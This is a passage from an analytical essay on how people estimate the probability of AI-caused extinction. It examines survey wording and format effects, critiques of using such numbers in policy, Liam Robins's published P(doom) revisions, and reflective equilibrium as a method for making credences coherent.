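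If everyone thinks one event is at most as probable as another, however, the median and average estimates for the first can't be higher than those for the second. A comparison of randomly assigned groups is therefore informative about individuals. The 2023 survey allows such a comparison because each respondent got one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

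| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in general. The medians alone are weak evidence of a problem, because people favour round numbers and a few different answers could move a median from 5% to 10%. The averages are better evidence, because if the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 3.2 points less than 1% of the time, given the sample sizes and the spread of the answers. The 2022 averages differed in the same direction, at 20.5% and 15.7%.

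Some respondents would therefore probably have given incoherent answers if they had received both questions separately. That doesn't mean they held incoherent credences beforehand, since many may have had no definite credence until they read the question. The wording about control suggests a way for the disaster to happen, which people who got the general wording had to think of for themselves. The survey doesn't show whether the general answers are too low because people overlooked this possibility, or the specific answers are too high because it made a vivid story.

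There is also some evidence about individuals, because nearly every respondent answered another question about extreme outcomes. Respondents had to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, and divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%. Almost the same group of people gave averages of 14% to 19% for extinction or disempowerment.

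A coherent person could answer this way if they thought AI was more dangerous in futures where such machines never exist, or did not count permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. Neither view seems common enough to explain the gap, so some respondents probably contradicted themselves. The format may again be responsible, because only people dividing up 100% have to take every point they give to disaster from another outcome.

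### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes it in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online platform. Their median answers were a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause.

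The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, 600,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

The same people gave both answers, so a difference between groups can't explain the fall. The examples contained no information about AI, so it is unlikely that people had learned something about the danger. The experiment is mainly evidence against the assumption that people can express an opinion as a number in any format without distorting it. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Other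 surveys that asked for percentages have also given quite different results. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports a median of about 15% from an earlier survey of the US public, although the most common answer was about 1%.

Karger's team later removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything on the list. If so, the figure of 1 in 30 million reflects the researchers' choice of examples more than anyone's credence.

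The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader attributed the difference in answers to the format, because people mostly use percentages for events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely. Another thought the examples mattered more. They discussed a test in which one version would use percentages with examples of tiny probabilities, and the other would use odds with examples of everyday events, such as the roll of a die.

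An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large as the public's would divide an estimate by 600. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had run the experiment on either group.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something tiny, because a person who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. This is a good reply to the idea that people are rounding, but a weaker one to the possibility that they use 5% to mean "unlikely". She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI, and who would have encountered other low probabilities by now, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. But people who were already worried are more likely to have spent time on the subject.

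Coherence can't settle which answer is better, because both pairs of estimates, for AI risk and total risk, obey the laws of probability. AI accounts for two fifths of the total risk when respondents answer in percentages and half when they answer in odds. The relative size of the two risks hardly changes, but both are much smaller in odds.

A rough comparison with other species suggests that the answers given as odds are too low. If the chance of extinction from all causes were 1 in 15 million between now and 2100, and stayed the same for every later period of that length, humanity could expect to survive for about a billion years, whereas mammal species typically last around a million. This makes the lower answer for total risk hard to accept. It also casts doubt on the lower answer for AI, which came from the same people in the same format, though it does not show that 2% is right.

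### Asking the same people twice

A better experiment would give each person both versions, with half starting with each. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with 1,147 people in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Participants answered two sets of questions in the first of seven surveys and again in the fifth, with the formats swapped. They answered other questions in between, which makes it harder to remember and repeat an earlier answer.

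A survey on AI risk with this design would show how many people change their answers, and whether the difference between groups comes from a few very large changes or many small ones. It would also show whether these people change their answers on other subjects. If they do, that would suggest a general difficulty with small probabilities.

Researchers could then show people their two answers side by side. If someone keeps both the date for tasks and the date for occupations, and explains that the occupations involve physical work, they had two different events in mind. If they give up one of the dates, it is the one they trust less. Their choice is useful evidence about second-order plausibility, but it only shows which date they are more confident in, and that date may still be wrong.

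To find out which format is more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. Karger's example is the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. The interviewer first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000. One example is weak evidence, but early results from a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts of low probabilities.

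The test's results depend heavily on the choice of questions, because a list of tiny probabilities tends to lower people's answers. That makes the answers more accurate if the events are rare and less accurate if they are not. A fair test would have to include events that sound far-fetched but have a probability of several percent, because AI catastrophe may be one of them. Researchers would still have to assume that a format that works for bee stings also works for an unprecedented event.

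### Discarding the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such numbers to make policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. For example, insurers have records of many car accidents, and astronomers can observe small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory.

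They also don't think a track record can help. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, while the second never states a number below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to reliably show that the first is better.

This example makes the problem look harder than it is. The two forecasters judge different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one event in a hundred shows the difference. If both judged the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough. Researchers can also compare people's estimates with known death rates. The stronger part of the argument is that skill at estimating known risks may not carry over to AI.

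Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Grace's figures are evidence against a narrower source of bias, that people concerned about extinction were more likely to take her survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

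In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a less drastic change. He asks how much of a person's uncertainty is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only that one of the six sides has a star, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6, and it allows up to four, a Plausibility of 4/6.

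An expert's 25% chance of catastrophe could mean 25% certainty that it will happen and 75% certainty that it won't. It could also mean 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't and 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker who hears only the 25% can't tell which the expert means.

Some apparent incoherence disappears under this approach. The earlier pair of 0.6 for an event and 0.3 for its negation is acceptable as two Beliefs, with 0.1 left for ignorance. This is close to Quine's suggestion that people could revise a law of logic to keep their other beliefs. However, the new numbers may not help anyone decide. In the example with 99.6% ignorance, the Belief in catastrophe is 0.1% and the Plausibility is 99.7%. Lohn recommends asking for this information alongside the probability, so the original probability can still conflict with others. Answers to the additional questions may also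 be just as sensitive to wording.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Quine, who was willing to revise any belief but advised disturbing the rest as little as possible. Discarding every number guarantees coherence, because no credences are left to conflict, but it also discards results that held up when the wording changed. AI researchers' medians for extinction or similarly bad outcomes were 5% or 10% on all four questions, which at least shows that some people in the field take the possibility seriously. Grace thinks this is a good reason to investigate the risk, but not to act on the exact figures.

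She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding whether to regulate AI already depends on a view of the risks. Karger would keep the numbers and attach more uncertainty to them. He had earlier considered how accurate such forecasts need to be, with Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock 2022).

Whether a rough probability is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would reduce the probability of AI extinction by one hundredth of its current value. If we count the loss as $1 million for each of eight billion people, the programme is worth its cost if the probability is above 1 in 8,000. The tournament's superforecasters, at 0.38%, and its AI experts, at 3%, should both support it despite their disagreement. At 1 in 30 million, the expected benefit is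 less than $3 million, and both should reject it. The programme's cost and effect and the value per person are invented, but the example shows why rough numbers can be good enough when people disagree by a factor of ten and useless when the answer format can change them by a factor of 600,000.

A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence offers a different reason to sympathize with Narayanan and Kapoor. It compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence because strict rules protect against bias, and warns that looser standards could more easily lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI regulation. But strict standards are slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. AI may not give us that long.

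## One forecaster's two repairs and the method of reflective equilibrium

Liam Robins kept his numbers and tried to make them consistent. In June 2025, while a mathematics student at George Washington University, he estimated the risk from AI step by step, got a figure far above what he believed, and made cuts that brought it down to about 3%. A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) called most of those cuts a mistake. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI kills everyone or ruins humanity's future.) He published his numbers both times, so readers can see which ones he blamed.

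### Eleven claims and a total that seemed too high

The list Robins used comes from Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. It contains eleven claims, at least one of which anyone who rejects the argument for AI doom must accept. Robins merged two of them into the question of whether people would stop a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours. He gave no probability to the eleventh, that worrying about AI doom is bad epistemology. "Superalignment" is the task of giving acceptable goals to AI far more intelligent than people.

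| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence makes AI moral | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People will stop a misaligned AI in time | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Superalignment is solvable | 20% | 20% | 20% |
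| Peace follows if it is solved | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Probability of doom from the claims** | 30.6% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| **Final probability of doom** | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The totals from the claims fit a calculation with two routes to doom. In the 2026 figures, 32.9 percentage points come from a misaligned AI that nobody stops and that spares nobody. The other 9.3 points come from futures in which AI turns out to be moral, unambitious or aligned, but peace fails anyway (a 20% chance). Applying that 20% to an AI that is good by nature is odd, and leaving it out in that case would have lowered the total for 23 June 2025 from 37.5% to 32.5%.

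Before he started, Robins had thought the probability of doom was somewhere between 1% and 5%, so even 30.6% seemed far too high. He multiplied it by three correction factors:

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had all failed.
- 0.2, because superforecasters thought humanity would probably be fine.
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials, who know the most, were not acting as if they expected a catastrophe.

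Together the factors come to 0.09, which reduced 30.6% to 2.76%. The first version of the article gave this figure, and some copies still do. The change to 3.38% came from a single claim. In a July 2025 debate, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins told Shapira that he had since read a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI agents. It persuaded him to lower the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That possibility was the largest part of the claim that AI won't try to conquer the universe, so his probability for the claim fell from 50% to 25%. The total from the claims rose to 37.5%, and 9% of that is 3.38%.

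Robins called the corrections Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, and he multiplied the probability. Applied to odds, the same three factors turn 37.5% into 5.1%. His method also capped the answer, as a reader noticed in a comment on the first article. Even if the claims had implied that doom was certain, the corrections would have reduced the probability to 9%. The reader also suspected that Robins would have picked different factors if the claims had given a different total.

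### The second repair

In the debate, Shapira attacked the corrections one at a time. He argued that people would observe humanity's survival so far whether or not extinction came in 2027, so it can't be evidence for either outcome. Robins conceded that this correction was "not properly Bayesian reasoning" but still wanted to count it somewhere. By the end, Robins had raised the three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which brought the total to about 8%.

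The 2026 article starts again from 3.38% and goes further. It drops the correction for failed predictions, partly for Shapira's reason and partly because most earlier prophets of doom were cranks, while leading AI researchers are among those warning now. It drops the correction for insiders because people can miss a risk or choose to take it, and because many insiders have since spoken up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI development.

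Robins still defers to superforecasters, but in a different way. He takes a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on his own 42.22%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He writes that most of the rise came from changing his method, and the numbers support this. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Final probability |
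|---|---|
| June 2025 figure | 3.38% |
| Use the 2026 probabilities for the claims | 3.80% |
| Drop the corrections for failed predictions and insiders | 8.44% |
| Give superforecasters 80% of the weight instead of multiplying by 0.2 | 9.15% |
| Reduce their weight to 60% | 17.42% |

The new probabilities for the claims add only 0.4 points if the old corrections are kept. If the new method is applied first, it raises the total from 3.38% to 15.5%, and the new probabilities add the last 1.9 points. Either way, the new probabilities account for less than a seventh of the rise. They also partly offset one another. Shorter timelines and less faith in moral AI would each have added 4.4 points to the 37.5% on their own, while greater confidence that people will respond to warning signs would have subtracted 3.5 points.

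How much each of the other changes adds depends on their order. In the table, lowering the weight on superforecasters adds more than dropping the two corrections, but if the weight changes first, dropping the corrections adds more.

The line between evidence and method is also less clear than the table makes it look. Robins trusts superforecasters less than he did partly because they failed to foresee AI's gold medal in mathematics, which is a fact about the world he learned after June 2025. The insiders' statement is another such fact. Both facts changed the total by changing how much he trusted a source, without changing his probability for any of the claims.

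Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. The choice of scale greatly affects the result. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 4.9%, almost exactly the "about 5%" he reported as his gut feeling at the end of the debate.

### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

Philosophers have a name for the state Robins was looking for, in which particular opinions and general rules fit each other after adjustments on both sides. It is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s to explain what justifies rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*

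Goodman noticed that people justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it agrees with inferences they accept. This is circular, but he thought the circle was harmless. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. The rules and inferences are justified once they agree.

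Rawls applied this to justice. A person begins with considered judgements, such as that slavery is wrong, and looks for principles that would explain them. If a judgement and a principle conflict, the person may revise either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as allowing judgements "at all levels of generality", from particular cases up to abstract conditions that any moral view should meet.

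Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrate the process with someone who believes that we should maximise average well-being and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. The conclusion that we should practise eugenics seems plainly wrong to them. They can ignore this intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or decide that this case differs enough from the ones the principle was meant for.

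In 1979 Norman Daniels distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts only their judgements and principles to fit each other, from wide reflective equilibrium, in which they also consider background theories. In ethics, these might be theories about what persons are or how societies work. They are useful only if they have some support independent of the judgements under examination. Otherwise they would only restate the person's opinions.

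For credences, the judgements include the probability of each claim and the direct estimate of the total probability. The principles are rules for combining these judgements, such as multiplying the probabilities of the steps or giving superforecasters a certain weight. The background theories include views about how reliable superforecasters are and what we can infer from humanity's survival. Almost nobody in this debate proposes revising the laws of probability.

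### Good's black box

The British statistician I. J. Good gave probability theory a similar role in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), treating it as a way to enlarge a body of beliefs and check it for contradictions. He later compared the theory to a black box. A person feeds in judgements and gets out discernments, Good's term for consequences that may not have been obvious. If a discernment looks wrong, the person reconsiders the judgements that produced it.

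Good allowed vague judgements, such as that one probability is larger than another or that a probability lies within some range. Robins told Shapira that his 95% error bars would run from about one in a thousand to 80% or 90%. On Good's view, someone this vague may have no contradiction to repair, since 3% and 37.5% both fall inside the range. The conflict appears when he insists on a single figure for each claim and another for the total.

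Good also suggested a way to find a prior that one can't state directly, which he called the device of imaginary results. The person imagines some evidence, asks how confident it would leave them, and works backwards with Bayes's theorem. Suppose Robins imagines a discovery that is ten times as probable if doom is coming as if it is not, and feels that it would leave him at even odds. His prior must then be 1 in 11, or about 9%. With a prior of 3.38%, he should be at only 26% after the discovery, and with a prior of 17.42%, at 68%. The exercise can't show which figure is right, but it gives him another judgement to compare with the rest, one he did not choose with the total in mind.

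### Robins's revisions, step by step

| Date | What conflicted | What Robins changed | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The total from the claims and his earlier opinion | Added three corrections to the total | 2.76% |
| 23 June 2025 | A claim and a new paper | The claim | 3.38% |
| July 2025 | The corrections and Shapira's arguments | Weakened the corrections | about 8% |
| August 2026 | The corrections and his own second thoughts, along with a year of news | Dropped two corrections, replaced the third and revised three claims | 17.42% |

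The revision of 23 June is the most ordinary, because Robins changed one judgement in response to evidence about it and the total changed accordingly. The July revision is a good example of wide reflective equilibrium, because Shapira's argument about survival concerned a background theory and would apply to any prediction of extinction. Robins accepted the argument but raised the factor only from 0.75 to 0.8, evidently because he gave more weight to his sense that the correction should count for something.

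That sense may not have been entirely wrong. Although nobody could look back on an extinction, survivors could look back on a technology that had killed a tenth of humanity. No technology has done so, which is some evidence that new technologies rarely cause disasters on that scale. Shapira's argument doesn't weaken this evidence.

The first revision is the hardest to defend. When a discernment looked wrong, Good would have had Robins re-examine the judgements that produced it, but Robins left them all unchanged and adjusted the output. He could legitimately bring in background theories about experts and history, and he told Shapira that he had been thinking along these lines all along, which was why his intuition had been 3%. But the sizes of the corrections were new, and he chose them knowing the total they had to reduce. He warned his readers that an argument for what the writer already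 believed is a red flag.

In both published repairs, Robins also doesn't say which of the probabilities in the table he would change. Together they imply a 42.2% probability of doom, so he can't hold them all if he really thinks it is 17.42%. Superforecasters who put the risk near 1% must disagree with him about at least one of the claims, and deferring to them on the total means deferring to them there too. If he changed only one of the probabilities, the chance that people stop a misaligned AI in time would have to rise from 30% to 83%, or the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 5% to 61%. In June 2025, the final 3.38% would have required putting the chance that AGI isn't coming soon at 92%.

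Robins could answer that his probabilities for the claims are only an "inside view", meaning what he would believe if he ignored everybody else's opinion. That would make him coherent. But then he has published no credence that takes superforecasters into account for alignment or any other step, and a policymaker deciding which step to work on learns only Robins's inside view.

### A formal model

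Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a model that a computer can run. The model contains a fixed pool of sentences, some of which imply others. The agent's commitments are the sentences the agent accepts, and these may contradict each other in ways the agent hasn't noticed. The theory is a consistent set of sentences, drawn from the same pool, that serve as principles.

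The model scores each combination of theory and commitments on three measures:

- *Account* is how closely the theory's consequences match the commitments. It falls when a commitment contradicts the theory or doesn't follow from it, and when the theory implies something the agent doesn't accept.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- *Faithfulness* is how well the current commitments preserve the ones the agent started with. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

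The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. The agent first picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The score never falls and the number of combinations is finite, so the process always stops.

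One of the worked examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out sentence 6. Sentence 2 implies sentences 5, 6 and 7 and rules out sentence 4. An agent begins by accepting sentences 3 to 7. No single principle covers all five, so the agent adopts sentences 2 and 3 as principles and gives up sentence 4. A theory with only one principle would be more systematic, so the agent then drops sentence 3, first from the theory and then from the commitments. After that nothing changes. The agent has given up two of the five original commitments and has a simple theory that explains the other three.

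But the starting point was symmetrical, and a theory built on the first sentence would have done equally well. The computer picks between the two theories at random. If the agent had begun by rejecting the sixth sentence instead of accepting it, there would have been no tie, and the process would have led to the first sentence.

Beisbart and colleagues then ran the model from 500 random sets of commitments. In 95% of the runs, the agent ended in a state with the highest possible score. In three quarters of those, the theory also implied every commitment and nothing else, which they call full reflective equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. The method therefore usually works as its supporters hoped, though an agent who takes the best available step each time can still stop before reaching the highest score.

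Later simulations with the same model tested whether agents agree. Of 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of these led to only one. Among 2,444 pairs of agents with different starting points, where each agent had a single full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one. The process still brought agents closer together.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a different model, in which agents consider one case at a time and respond to each conflict in one of the ways described above. Agents with the same starting point can reach different conclusions, because one ignores an intuition where another changes the principle. Shared intuitions, rules and habits for handling conflicts all reduced the divergence, but agents who shared much of this could still diverge.

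These agents accept a sentence, reject it or take no position, but they don't have credences. The model of Beisbart and colleagues doesn't record whether an agent is surer of one commitment than another, although they say this would be easy to add. The least-squares reconciliation of Lindley and colleagues is a rough counterpart for probabilities, since it also favours small changes to the starting point. But it has no step for choosing a theory, which is where Robins made his largest changes.

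### Judgements that start without credibility

A set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and have nothing else in its favour. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made this objection to Goodman in 1980, using the gambler's fallacy. Many gamblers judge that tails is due after a run of heads, and on reflection they accept the general rule that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Their judgements agree with the rule, but both are wrong.

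Defenders of the method reply that it requires more than a coherent position, as Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*. In a wide equilibrium, the gambler's rule must also agree with probability theory and casino records, and it does not. Rawls also excluded judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

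This filter would remove most of what Robins began with. He wrote in 2025 that the 80% for peace was based only on vibes, and that he was out of his depth on superalignment and on whether intelligence makes a being moral. Few people can think about the chance that AI kills them and their families without some fear or hope, so the gut feeling about the total might not pass either. David Lewis was more permissive. He held that intuitions are simply opinions and that the philosopher's job is to bring all of them into equilibrium. His approach seems more practical for AI, where a strict filter would leave too little to work with, but the forecaster then needs to record which judgements were weak.

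The reply from background theories is also weaker here than in the casino case, because casinos have records of millions of bets. Robins would need a theory of how well people judge unprecedented risks, and his best evidence, the record of superforecasters, covers other kinds of events.

### Many possible end points

The simulations confirm that the method often fails to select one answer. Kelly and McGrath argued in 2010 that this makes it too weak to justify anything, since two people could follow it perfectly and still disagree. The same problem easily arises with credences. Two people share the earlier credences of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05. One notices the conflict while reading about the dangers of AI and raises the total from 0.05 to 0.16. The other notices it while reading about failed predictions of doom and lowers the conditional credence from 0.2 to 0.0625. Both are now coherent, so neither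 has a remaining conflict to prompt further change.

Supporters reply that the method accepts several answers, but far from all of them. The seven sentences in the worked example allow 2,186 starting positions, but the four that Beisbart and colleagues describe in detail lead to only two end points. The method also rules out some positions entirely, including every incoherent set of credences. A person can therefore accept that reasonable people will disagree about AI without accepting that all credences are equally good.

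This is a fair answer to the charge that anything goes, though it doesn't help somebody who has to act on the number. With the same claims and the same superforecasters, Robins could have defended 4.9%, 17.42% or, by giving superforecasters no weight, 42.2%. The difference might matter less if people kept comparing their reasons, since Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that real communities reach agreement mainly by interacting. The debate with Shapira moved Robins from 3% to 8% in about an hour, though he was still far from Shapira's estimate of about 50%.

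### Feelings that override sound steps

In June 2025 Robins rejected the result of a calculation because the total felt wrong, despite having no particular doubt about any of the steps. Reflective equilibrium permits this, and critics such as Richard Brandt have called the method too conservative for that sort of reason. If people may reject any argument whose conclusion they dislike, they can never learn anything surprising from an argument.

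It is sometimes right to reject a conclusion before finding the mistake in the argument. Someone shown a proof that 1 equals 2 knows that one of the steps is wrong, even if they can't say which, because they have far more reason to believe that 1 does not equal 2 than to trust their checking of the algebra. A gut estimate of 3% for an unprecedented event has no such support. Robins told Shapira that he didn't regard his gut as especially reliable, and his gut estimate had moved from 3% to about 5% by the end of their conversation.

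Beisbart and colleagues respond to the charge of conservatism by saying that it depends on the weights. The more weight an agent gives to faithfulness, the less readily the agent will drop the starting commitments. In their own examples, faithfulness gets a weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.55 for systematicity. This response shows that the disagreement is about the weights but does not settle it, because the method leaves open what they should be. Beisbart and colleagues mention that each person might choose their own weights, and admit that the method might then seem quite arbitrary.

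A more useful reply, at least for forecasters, is to weigh a feeling by how often similar feelings have been right. A doctor's hunch that a patient is sicker than the tests indicate deserves attention if such hunches have often been right. Nobody has a track record of hunches about human extinction, so a feeling that 37.5% is too high is a good reason to check the steps again but hardly justifies dividing the figure by eleven.

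### How this differs from a Bayesian division of blame

Dorling and Strevens would have asked Robins for different information.

| | Bayesian division of blame | Reflective equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | A coherent set of plausibilities, one for each credence | The credences themselves, even if incoherent |
| Other inputs | How the credences' errors are related and, for Dorling, how probable the conflict is under each possible error | Background theories, and some view of how to trade fit against simplicity and faithfulness |
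| Result | The probability that each credence is faulty | A revised set of credences |
| Left to judgement | Where the plausibilities come from | Which repair to choose when several fit, and when to stop |

Take the conflict of 23 June 2025, between a total of 37.5% from the claims and a gut feeling of about 3%. Suppose each of the nine probabilities has a second-order plausibility of 0.9, the gut feeling has 0.5, and all of them are independent. The chance that all nine are sound is 0.9⁹, or 0.39. After the conflict, Strevens's rule gives:

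| What is faulty | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only one or more of the claims' probabilities | 0.38 |
| Only the gut feeling | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.38 |

The gut feeling therefore has a 0.62 chance of being faulty, and the list has a 0.76 chance of containing at least one fault. On these invented figures, Robins was right in 2025 to suspect the list but wrong not to suspect the gut feeling too. His 2026 compromise between his own total and somebody else's looks more sensible, though he reached it in a different way.

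Dorling would also consider the direction of the conflict. Soares complained that long lists make the total too low, but here the list gave a total twelve times higher than the gut feeling, so that mistake can't explain the gap. The extra 20% for a failure of peace might explain some of it, but removing that second route entirely would still have left a total of 27.7%. The direction of the conflict therefore shifts some blame from the list to the gut feeling, and reflective equilibrium has no rule that would have required Robins to consider it.

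But nothing in the Bayesian calculation would prompt Robins to question the 0.9 or the 0.5. A person working towards a wide equilibrium can ask why they trust a source, as Robins did with AI company insiders, and stop trusting it if the reasons are bad. A Bayesian can represent the same change by assigning a probability to the source's reliability beforehand. But Robins hadn't thought carefully enough about the insiders' motives in 2025 to assign one, and Bayes's theorem has no step for noticing that an earlier argument was naive.

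Deference to superforecasters is hard for both methods. Robins considered using Bayes's theorem for it in 2026 and decided that the theorem alone doesn't determine how far to move towards someone he only partly trusts. The investigator model of Lindley and colleagues would determine this, but only if he could first supply the probabilities that superforecasters would answer 0.88% if doom were coming and if it were not. If the first were half the second, his 42.2% would fall to 27%. For it to fall to 17.42%, the first would have to be a little over a quarter of the second. Robins chose the 60% weight without estimating either probability.
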